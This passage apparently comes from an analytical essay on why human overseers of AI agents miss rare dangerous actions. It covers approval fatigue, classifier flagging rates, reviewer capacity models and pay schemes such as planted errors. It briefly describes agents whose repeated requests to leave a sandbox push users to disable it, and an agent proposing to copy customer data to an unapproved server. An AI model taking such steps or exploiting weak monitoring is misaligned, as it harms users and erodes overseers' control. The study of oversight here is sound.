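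Suppose careful reading costs $2 of a user's time and raises the chance of catching a harmful case by 40 percentage points, and each catch prevents a $1,000 loss. If 1% of cases are harmful, careful reading saves an average of $4 per case, so it is worth doing. If a safety measure cuts that share to 0.2%, careful reading saves only 80 cents per case, which is less than it costs, so a sensible user skims.

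Some of the evidence fits this well. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when the stakes were low, time was short or the system had been doing a good job. One said that carelessness was a problem of discipline, because he knew he was doing it. The flight simulation also fits, because people neglected the monitoring only when they had other tasks. Evans and her co-authors think it is usually wise to be slow to report rare events, such as flying saucers, because most apparent sightings are of something else.

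But people who save effort sensibly should know they are taking a risk. The programmers who missed hidden defects mostly believed that their code met all the requirements. Fleck and Mitroff's participants used the correction key almost entirely to reverse misses, so they had not decided that those targets weren't worth finding. The theory also doesn't easily explain the participants whose automation was constantly unreliable, because they had good reason to watch it closely.

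Rewards offer a more direct test of whether people are only weighing costs and benefits. If they were, a large enough reward for rare targets should cancel the effect of their rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards did help people detect rare targets faster and more accurately. But when the rarer targets carried the higher rewards, how common a target was still had more influence than its reward, so rewards did not remove the problem in this experiment. How far pay changes the effort of real overseers is a separate question.

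I think sensibly saving effort explains much of why people decide to check less, but little of why they miss things while they believe they are checking. The calculation above also requires an overseer to know p and g. A user who approves a harmful command and never learns of the harm will count it as another success, and so will underestimate p and overestimate how well their skimming works.

### Remedies for attention

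Software could make its failures more conspicuous, for example by marking requirements that no test has covered. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the visible failures had at best a brief effect. The results shown between rounds may have helped more, since participants fixed nearly twice as many hidden defects afterwards. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better aimed. However, every participant saw the results, so the effect of seeing them can't be separated from the effect of practice. One participant also said that the results made them suspect a trap, which people at work don't usually do.

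Experiments on visual search also give reason to expect only modest gains from remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried in later work, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

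Fleck and Mitroff's correction key, which let people take back an answer, cut misses of the rarest targets from 27% to 10% in the group that had it. A coding agent could similarly wait a few seconds after each approval, so that a user who had read the command but approved it out of habit could cancel. This has little downside and seems well worth trying, but it wouldn't help someone who never read the command, or who read it and judged it safe.

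Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An overseer who writes down a judgement first has something to compare with the system's answer. This suits a radiologist, who can read a scan without help, better than someone approving a single command, who has nothing to judge until the agent proposes it. A programmer could write down what the finished code must do, and how to test it, before reading what the agent wrote. That would address the generic check, the most common failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, but the evidence on agreement doesn't establish that people would then catch more of the rare errors.

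Warning people about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The review of complacency and bias concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

**Breaks and rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues' position paper also recommends rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. The support for this is indirect. If attention fades after about half an hour of uneventful watching, as in the studies that Bainbridge cited, shorter turns should help. But breaks do not eliminate the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants were offered a break every 200 images and strongly encouraged to take it if they were tired or bored. They were also told before each set how common targets would be, and had been instructed to resist answering "absent" out of habit. Without the correction key, they still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

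Rotating overseers has a drawback when the work needs context. An overseer who takes over halfway through an agent's task may be fresher, but knows less about what the user asked for and what the agent has already tried.

The flight simulation also suggests giving people time when monitoring is their only task. A user could stop other work for ten minutes to review what an agent has done, instead of glancing at it between emails. That should reduce complacency, but not the prevalence effect, which occurred even when people's only task was searching for tools.

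The effect of adding a second or third reviewer depends partly on how their answers are combined. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which groups of people labelling images showed the same prevalence effect as individuals. Groups mostly made fewer errors than individuals, but they missed more targets when only 10% of the images were targets.

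The reason is simple arithmetic. If each reviewer independently catches a harmful case with probability h, a majority of three catches it with probability

h³ + 3h²(1 − h).

When three reviewers each catch less than half of harmful cases, a majority vote catches fewer than one reviewer would alone. If each catches 40%, for example, the majority catches only about 35%. If one objection is enough to stop a case, the same three catch 78%, but they also raise more false alarms. The 78% figure assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent, and reviewers who have all grown used to the same well-behaved agent may well miss the same cases.

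## What happens when too many cases are sent to people

A developer who worries that overseers are missing dangerous cases may show them more cases. A monitor that flags anything doubtful misses few dangerous actions, but it also flags many harmless ones. People who get too many requests tend to start approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Hospitals and computer security teams have a similar problem with automated warnings, which they call alert fatigue.

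Both are effects of load, the amount a person has to review. Load differs from rarity, which is how uncommon dangerous cases are among those reviewed. If a moderator's queue grows from 50 posts to 500 and one in ten is still dangerous, any drop in the catch rate is probably due to load. If the queue stays at 50 posts but only one is dangerous, the drop is probably due to rarity. A cautious monitor causes both problems at once, because it makes the queue longer and fills it with harmless cases.

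### How caution fills a queue

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged before deciding. According to error rates Anthropic published in March 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

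Suppose an agent attempts 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a person reviews every action that the classifier flags.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to people | 8,585 | 483 |
| Dangerous cases among them | 93 | 83 |
| Share of the queue that is dangerous | 1.1% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions that nobody reviews | 7 | 17 |

This scenario is hypothetical, since few of auto mode's blocks reach a person. The example is closer to how a moderation queue or a security team works.

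A false alarm rate of 8.5% may not sound terrible, yet almost 99% of the cases in the longer queue are harmless. The cause is the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. If p is the base rate, m the classifier's miss rate and f its false alarm rate, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

Here 0.1% of actions are dangerous, so there are 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one. Flagging even a small share of the harmless actions therefore produces far more false alarms than real ones.

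The longer queue contains about ten more dangerous actions than the shorter one. Reviewers have to read some 8,100 extra cases to find them, or nearly 800 for each. At 30 seconds a case, the longer queue takes 72 hours to read and the shorter one takes four. The extra reading is also worthless if it makes reviewers careless enough. If they catch 90% of the dangerous cases in the shorter queue, they have to catch at least 80% of those in the longer one to stop as many.

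The miss rates are much less certain than the false alarm rates. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, but it had only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses. Nine misses out of 52 would be about 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. So the advantage of ten dangerous actions could easily be larger or smaller. The queue lengths are more reliable because they depend almost entirely on false alarms.

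Safety training reduces the share of cases sent to people that are dangerous. If a better-trained agent attempts only 10 dangerous actions in 100,000, and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the two stages together still send about 408 cases to people, but only 2% of them are dangerous.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with showing formally that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. They also cite measurements from one security operations centre (a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack), where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

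### When more review makes a system less safe

The formula for the residual failure rate treated the overseer's catch rate as a single number. To include fatigue, the catch rate has to depend on how many cases the person has already reviewed. Turan (2026), an independent researcher, uses a simple version in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous case is

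r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous case among the first 25. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

Suppose 20 such reviewers share the classifier's queue equally, and the dangerous cases are spread evenly through it. With the shorter queue, each reviewer gets about 24 cases, and together they catch all 83 dangerous ones. With the longer queue, each gets about 430 cases, their average catch rate falls to 28%, and they catch about 26 of the 93 dangerous ones. The developer would need 344 reviewers to get through the longer queue without exceeding anyone's capacity.

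Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen because they are hard to judge. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score. A guard (the program that decides whether to ask a person) allowed actions that scored below a threshold and escalated the rest. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the guard or the tired reviewer had allowed them.

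| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger that passes at that rate | Danger that passes if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more cases helps at first, because a reviewer can catch dangerous actions that the guard would have allowed. Beyond the safest escalation rate, the added cases have the lowest risk scores of any sent to the reviewer. Most are harmless, and reviewing them uses up attention needed for dangerous actions later in the queue.

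If Turan leaves fatigue out, the same 125 actions favor the opposite policy. He counted allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times worse than a false alarm, so escalating almost everything scored best. A developer who weighs misses and false alarms carefully, but assumes that the reviewer never tires, could therefore choose a threshold that sends people far too many cases.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people's reviews, and he says the result follows from this assumption. His reviewer also makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's hired testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session. Two thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, including many that only need approval, so the set does not resemble an ordinary day's work. With fewer dangerous actions, the extra escalations would be even less useful.

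Which actions are dangerous is also debatable. Turan had an AI model label the actions under three reviewer personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The personas agreed only moderately, and the pragmatic one called 87 actions safe while the cautious one called 45. No human raters took part, so this is weak evidence of how much people would disagree.

The order of the queue matters more than it appears to from the table. In Turan's model, reviewing a case lowers the catch rate only for the cases that come after it. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end could never let more danger through, and escalating everything would be as safe as any other policy. A moderator can sort a queue this way, but a programmer approving an agent's commands usually can't, because the agent waits for each answer before choosing its next command.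 The argument against escalating everything is therefore strongest for live approvals.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe FALCON, a system that counts the cases a person has handled. FALCON uses both this count and the next case to choose whether to defer, so it may send a difficult image to a fresh reviewer but classify a similar one itself late in the session.

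Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, with simulated reviewers who improved briefly and then tired. Averaged over different amounts of human involvement, FALCON was about one to three percentage points more accurate than the best rival system. In another test on one collection, its advantage was less than one point when reviewers hardly tired and five points when they tired quickly, so keeping count of cases helps mainly where fatigue is severe.

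Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON using a decline measured in real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON still did better than the alternatives. But the reviewers in this test were also simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that their model treats every case as equally tiring.

FALCON's method of letting the classifier decide when a reviewer is tired may not suit AI agents. It makes sense for images because a classifier's guess can be better than an exhausted person's. But when a guard has low confidence about a command that would delete a database, it can block the command or hold it until a rested reviewer is available. This takes longer, but no one has to choose between a tired reviewer and no reviewer.

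### Measured alert fatigue

Both models assume that people get worse as the number of reviews adds up. Evidence from hospitals and clinics is less tidy.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.3 million reminders (for instance, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

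Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Ancker and her co-authors also followed six newly introduced reminders and did not find the decline in acceptance they would have expected if clinicians were growing used to them.

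In this study, the total amount of work mattered less than how many requests needed attention in one visit and how often the same requests were repeated. If the same holds for AI agents, a model that only counts reviews would be incomplete, because a user may cope well with forty different prompts spread over a day and badly with the same prompt ten times in an hour.

The study compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether people grow used to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

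Rejecting an alert can be the right decision. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes might make a painkiller unsuitable, and found that clinicians were more likely to override them with each additional alert. However, the warnings also appeared when patients renewed a prescription, and clinicians have good reason to ignore a warning if the patient has already taken the drug without trouble. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, acceptance rates alone don't show whether people are fatigued or using good judgement.

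Some people go further and turn off whatever is sending the alerts. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, and that in some cases staff had deliberately disabled alarms. Zhong and colleagues describe the same response to coding agents that run commands in a sandbox and ask to rerun them outside it whenever a command fails. The repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off, which leaves them less protected than if the tool had asked less often.

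Security teams clearly have too many alerts, but researchers know less about how the load affects analysts' judgement. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 figure of 4,484 alerts per team per day, 67% of which could not be acted on. The figure comes from Vectra AI, which sells security software and benefits if the problem looks large. Ndichu and colleagues say that analysts cope by suppressing whole groups of alerts and skimming by severity score. They also cite evidence that analysts make worse decisions under a stream of false alarms, but it is qualitative and based on the analysts' own perceptions.

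### Code review when output triples

People can also have more to review because the agents produce more work, even if nobody makes a monitor more cautious. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, using records of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. By April 2026 developers were each opening about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed around 90% of pull requests to AI.

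The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company used automated reviewers to meet much of the demand.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

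The total number of pull requests also tripled, so by these figures the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total.

The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests a fixed capacity for detailed review more than a gradual loss of care. The rise in approvals without comment could also be harmless, because someone can read a change closely and find nothing to say. The company also chose to let automated review and approval replace some human review, so reviewer fatigue can't explain the whole shift.

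He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to disaster. But reversals are a coarse measure that misses undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. Results from one company also can't show how much review another could safely give up.

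Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of AI research code and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand changed lines, on both AI-written and other code. Some of that decline could come from longer pull requests rather than less careful reading. Reviewers were also less likely to look at AI-written pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

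### Thresholds, batching and staffing

A developer can set the threshold based on how many cases people can review carefully. If 40 reviewers can each handle 25 cases a day, the monitor should send about 1,000 a day, starting with those most likely to be dangerous. In the earlier example, that would cover the 483 cases that the full classifier flagged and roughly 500 that only the first stage flagged.

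Designers have often ignored this limit. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for analysing security incidents and found that only one took the analyst's time into account.

Reviewer capacity alone is a bad target for setting a monitor's threshold, because flagging fewer cases always reduces the load. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a system that dismisses every alert gives analysts no work and misses every attack. It therefore recommends reading the share of alerts sent to people together with the share of attacks dismissed. If the monitor still misses too much when it sends people as many cases as they can handle, no threshold will solve the problem, and the developer needs a better monitor, more reviewers or an agent with fewer permissions. Developers should also check the threshold again after each round of safety training, because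 almost every case flagged at the old threshold may now be a false alarm.

Batching means collecting cases so that a person can review them together. Zhong and colleagues' file system does this by holding an agent's changes until the user accepts them. With this system, agents completed 112 routine tasks as successfully as they did with ordinary prompts, and needed fewer responses from the user. A reviewer can also take the riskiest cases in a batch first, deal with duplicates once, and choose when to read the batch. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that they open a patient's chart with a specific goal, so an alert about something else is not a priority at that moment.

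But irreversible actions, such as sending out a password, can't wait for batch review. Batches can also grow too large to read, and a user with 200 changes and one "accept" button may be no more careful than one who clicked through 200 prompts. Silencing repeated warnings carries a similar risk. The study of painkiller alerts suggests letting clinicians "snooze" a warning for a year, which seems reasonable for a patient who tolerates the drug. But an agent's command can look the same and become dangerous when the files or the destination change, so a snooze should end when either changes.

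Adding reviewers is the most direct remedy, and it works best if the system accounts for how many cases each one can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a method that estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge a given case correctly, then distributes the cases without exceeding anyone's limit. The method needs those limits as input, so a company still has to find out how many cases its reviewers can read before their catch rate falls.

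He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as the capacity to write code. They advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, to decide in advance which changes may go through without a person, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Some companies reject human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Other companies insist that people stay involved at every step. If they can't hire enough reviewers, they will have to limit how much their agents produce.

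## How pay, deadlines and blame affect the effort of checking

Hiring more reviewers only helps if they have a reason to read what they receive. An overseer can have the time and skill to catch an AI's mistakes and still gain almost nothing by looking for them. One remedy is to pay people for accurate work, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

### The contracting paradox

An employer can't see how carefully someone checked a case, so it pays for correct results. When the AI is nearly always right, a person who approves everything earns nearly all of that pay, so the employer has to offer more as the AI improves to make checking worthwhile. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer may therefore delay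 adopting a better AI, let the AI work unchecked, or choose a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives the paradox in a simple model. The AI makes an error with probability p. The overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which in the simplest version is also the chance of catching an error. Effort costs the overseer e²/2, so in dollars, full attention to one case costs 50 cents' worth of time and trouble.

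Suppose the employer pays R dollars for each correct output. An output is wrong only if the AI errs and the overseer misses the error, so the overseer expects to gain

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

from each case. A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and raises the cost at the rate e. The overseer does best by stopping where the two are equal:

e = pR.

If p halves and R stays the same, effort halves too. To keep effort at 0.5, the employer has to raise R as the AI improves.

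| AI's error rate (p) | Pay per correct output needed for e = 0.5 | Expected pay per case | Cases in which the overseer catches an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | 5% |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | 0.05% |

In every row, checking takes effort worth 12.5 cents to the overseer and adds 25 cents to their expected pay. They would earn the rest of that pay even if they approved everything without checking, so at p = 0.1% the employer pays almost $500 a case for work that the AI got right by itself.

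The result depends on pay never falling below zero. If the employer could fine the overseer $500 for each error that got through, the average fine at p = 0.1% would be only 25 cents a case, and a modest wage would cover it. But few people would take a job that pays cents per case and occasionally costs them $500.

### Spot checks and other pay schemes

Checking only a random sample of outputs saves the employer some work, but it doesn't give the overseer a better reason to look. Suppose the employer checks 5% of outputs and pays only for the checked outputs that are right. The overseer's effort is now 0.05 × pR, so R has to be 20 times higher to keep effort at 0.5, and the expected pay per case is the same as before. At p = 0.1%, the AI is right in 999 of every 1,000 cases the employer samples, and an overseer who read none of them would pass those 999 checks.

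Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends well beyond this example. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, and the overseer values every dollar equally, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They then consider any scheme in which pay depends only on which outputs are right and never falls when another output is right. These include bonuses for high overall accuracy and schemes that compare one overseer's answers with another's. For an overseer who values every dollar equally, expected pay must still be at least

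C log(1/p),

where C depends on how much effort the employer wants. For people who dislike risk, the minimum is higher.

This limit also grows without bound as p approaches zero, but much more slowly. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples. The general theorem therefore does not rule out schemes that cost far less than paying for each correct output.

The proof also requires one payment rule to sustain effort at every value of p, but an employer who knows p can design a rule for that value. At p = 0.1%, for example, the employer could check a batch of 1,000 outputs and pay $824 only if all of them are right. An overseer who puts the same effort into every case would choose e = 0.5 and earn the bonus about 61% of the time, which costs the employer about 50 cents a case. However, the employer would have to check all 1,000 outputs to find out whether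 one overseer had checked them, and a careful overseer would lose the whole bonus for missing a single error.

The theorem doesn't cover schemes that pay for something other than correct final outputs, such as a bounty for each AI error that the overseer corrects. At p = 0.1%, a $500 bounty produces an effort of 0.5, yet the employer pays it in only one of every 2,000 cases on average, or 25 cents a case. The employer also has to verify only the cases in which an overseer claims to have found an error. But overseers may go for months without earning a bounty, which may discourage those who dislike risk or have begun to doubt that any errors are left.

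### Planted errors as a reason to look

Yin and colleagues propose to add errors on purpose. In a small random share of cases, ρ, the employer replaces the AI's output with one that it knows to be wrong. The overseer earns a bonus, b, for correcting it. Since the overseer can't tell which cases are planted, they choose the same effort for all of them:

e = ρb.

The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If the employer plants errors in 5% of cases and pays $10 for each one the overseer catches, effort is 0.5. The expected bonus is 25 cents a case (0.05 × $10 × 0.5), whether the AI errs in 10% of the remaining cases or 0.1%.

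That costs the same on average as the bounty, but it pays out in small, frequent amounts. Someone also has to prepare the planted cases, and the overseer spends 5% of their working time on cases whose answers the employer already knows.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data. It reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. However, the labellers were simulated and chose their effort according to the formula. The scheme still did better when they responded less strongly to the bonus than expected, but these tests don't show that real people would work harder.

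**Planted errors have to look real.** If an overseer thinks an ordinary case has a 4% chance of being planted instead of 5%, effort on that case falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If overseers can recognise every planted error, they have no reason to check anything else, and the employer will see them catch every planted error while real ones go through. Yin and colleagues think the safest source is a stock of genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. But safety training may have stopped the current model from making those mistakes, so overseers could become good at finding errors that no longer occur. At a real error rate of p = 0.1%, planted errors outnumber real ones by about 50 to one, so overseers have many chances to learn what planted errors look like.

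**Errors planted to test overseers also have to be harmless.** This is easy in data labelling, where the employer can discard the wrong answers it planted. With an AI agent, the software has to block a planted command even if the user approves it. In medicine, a planted diagnosis must never reach the patient. A test can also cause real disruption if a good overseer does more than press "reject", for example by shutting down a server or waking a colleague in response to a planted attack.

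Staff have to accept the use of planted errors. Yin and colleagues assume that overseers know how often errors are planted and what the bonus is, so the scheme can't work in secret. They call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for people's autonomy, but their study used simulated workers, so it can't show whether staff would see planted errors as a fair part of the job or as a trap. Acceptance probably also depends on what happens after a miss, since losing a $10 bonus is much easier to accept than a mark in a personnel file.

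Paying people to catch planted errors best suits raters, moderators and other hired reviewers, because someone already pays them by the case or the hour. It's less clear who would pay a programmer for catching planted errors from their own coding agent. Bonuses also can't remove the limits on attention that make people miss rare targets even when they are looking for them.

### When less checking is the right choice

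Checking less can be sensible when errors become rare, as the earlier comparison of costs and benefits showed. The effort model also shows how much less. Suppose each missed error costs $10 and the overseer bears that cost themselves. The total cost of a case is then

10p(1 − e) + e²/2,

which is lowest when e = 10p, up to a maximum of 1.

| AI's error rate | Best effort | Missed errors, as a share of all cases | Cost of missed errors | Cost of effort | Total cost per case |
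|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0% | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.375 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 1.6% | $0.16 | $0.02 | $0.18 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.9% | $0.09 | $0.005 | $0.095 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of cases with a missed error rises from zero to 2.5%, but the total cost falls by a quarter because the saved effort outweighs the harm from the additional misses. Looking only at missed errors would therefore make the better AI seem worse. In this model, a better AI never raises the total cost as long as the overseer chooses the best level of effort.

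The same effort also catches more errors where errors are concentrated. Suppose an AI errs in 1% of cases, all of them in a recognisable tenth of the work. Its error rate within that tenth is 10%, so paying $5 for each correct output there is enough to keep effort at 0.5, at a cost of about 48 cents per case across all the work. If the same errors could turn up anywhere, the employer would have to pay almost $50 a case to catch as many. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. A monitor that picks out suspicious cases can have the same effect on incentives.

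In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Purdue University economist Alex Moehring suggests that where the AI is very confident, it may be better to automate the decision completely and send people the harder cases than to keep a person nominally in charge of everything.

**When the harm falls on others.** The defence of less checking fails if the overseer doesn't bear the full cost of a miss. Suppose a missed error still does $10 of harm, split equally between the overseer and a customer. The overseer now chooses effort e = 5p, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 20%, they check everything fully, and the total cost is 50 cents a case. If the developer cuts the error rate to 10%, effort falls to 0.5 and the total cost rises to 62.5 cents. The overseer's own cost falls from 50 cents to 37.5 cents, but the customer loses more than the overseer gains.

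*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar conflict between workers and the institutions that employ them. In its illustrative example, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65% of the time, and the institution loses twice as much as the worker when the task fails. A moderately efficient worker who is poor at spotting AI errors can raise their own payoff from 2 to 3.1, in the model's units, by handing the task to the AI and not checking the result, because this saves them the effort of doing the task. The institution's payoff then falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

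In this model, a worker's best choice is either to do the whole task by hand or to delegate all of it, so a slight improvement in the AI can make them switch from one to the other. An employer who watches for a gradual decline in care may get no warning. Telling workers about automation bias would change nothing in this model, because their choice doesn't come from laziness or bias.

An employer can also choose too little checking to save on wages. Suppose the error rate p is 1% and each missed error costs the employer $1,000. An effort of 0.5, which catches half the errors, would save the employer $5 a case and cost the overseer only 12.5 cents. But if the employer can pay only for correct outputs, it has to pay $49.75 a case to get that effort, so it doesn't pay for it.

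*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that AI greatly reduces the effort of passable work but only slightly reduces the effort of careful work. Suppose careful work takes effort worth $5 to the worker and always succeeds, while passable work takes $3 of effort and succeeds 80% of the time. The employer has to pay at least $10 for a success to make the additional $2 of effort worthwhile. If AI reduces the effort to $4 and $1, the difference grows to $3 and the employer has to pay at least $15, even though both kinds of work have become easier. The employer may then redesign the job around passable work and stop paying for verification, even where careful work would create more value in total. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same free-riding in investment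 projects, where a better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks.

An overseer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 5% will choose an effort of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which raises the total cost from 37.5 to 45.5 cents a case. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misperceptions can keep a more capable AI from improving the joint result. A developer can make overseers more likely to underestimate the risk by announcing that errors are rarer without mentioning that the remaining ones are more serious. If the error rate halves while the cost of each miss doubles, the overseer should check just as carefully as before.

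### Deadlines, conflicts of interest and blame

Many overseers earn no bonus for accuracy, but other parts of their job still reward or punish them for checking. Output targets are a common example. At the company He and colleagues studied, an approval helped meet the target for merged pull requests whether or not the reviewer had read the code.

Targets can reduce checking more than the earlier formula suggests. Suppose checking also slows the overseer's progress towards a target, and this costs them 20 cents for each unit of effort. Their effort is now pR − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. With pay of $5 per correct output, effort is 0.3 when p is 10% and 0.05 when p is 5%. It reaches zero when p is 4%, where the same overseer would make an effort of 0.2 without the target. People under a deadline may therefore stop checking altogether while errors are still fairly common.

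One remedy is to make checking easier. In the simplest model, halving the cost of effort has the same effect on the overseer as doubling R. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide for software developers, says that verification must take less effort than uncritical acceptance. That isn't possible when the user can approve a command with one click, but developers can narrow the gap by showing what a change does and letting the reviewer run it. The guide also criticises managers who simply tell reviewers to pay more attention. Cachon likewise expects better results from anything that makes inspection faster or easier.

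Some overseers gain from approving what an agent proposes. An agent's user, for example, usually wants the task finished. If the agent proposes to copy a customer database to an unapproved server, approving lets the user go home on time, while the customers bear most of the risk. Refusing means finding another way to do the task. The user therefore has a reason not to look closely, since finding a problem would oblige them to stop. Making checks easier helps little, because the user would prefer not to know. The hiring manager in Sterz and colleagues' example has a milder version of the same conflict.

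A bonus for stopping bad actions could offset the user's interest in approving them, but it would have to be worth more to the user than finishing the task. It's often simpler to give the decision to someone who gains nothing from approval. Involving a second person takes time, so this makes sense mainly for actions that could harm people other than the user. That person also needs protection from the user's deadline, or they will face the same conflict.

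The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A user who approved a harmful command after two hundred harmless ones is an obvious candidate, because there is a record of the click but perhaps not of the design decisions that made careful reading so unlikely.

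In the simple model, blame works like a fine. If an overseer expects to lose B for each missed error, their effort is pB, which falls as the AI improves, just as it does with pay. But people can lose a career over one mistake, which is a bigger loss than any deduction an employer would make from wages, so blame may keep effort up for longer.

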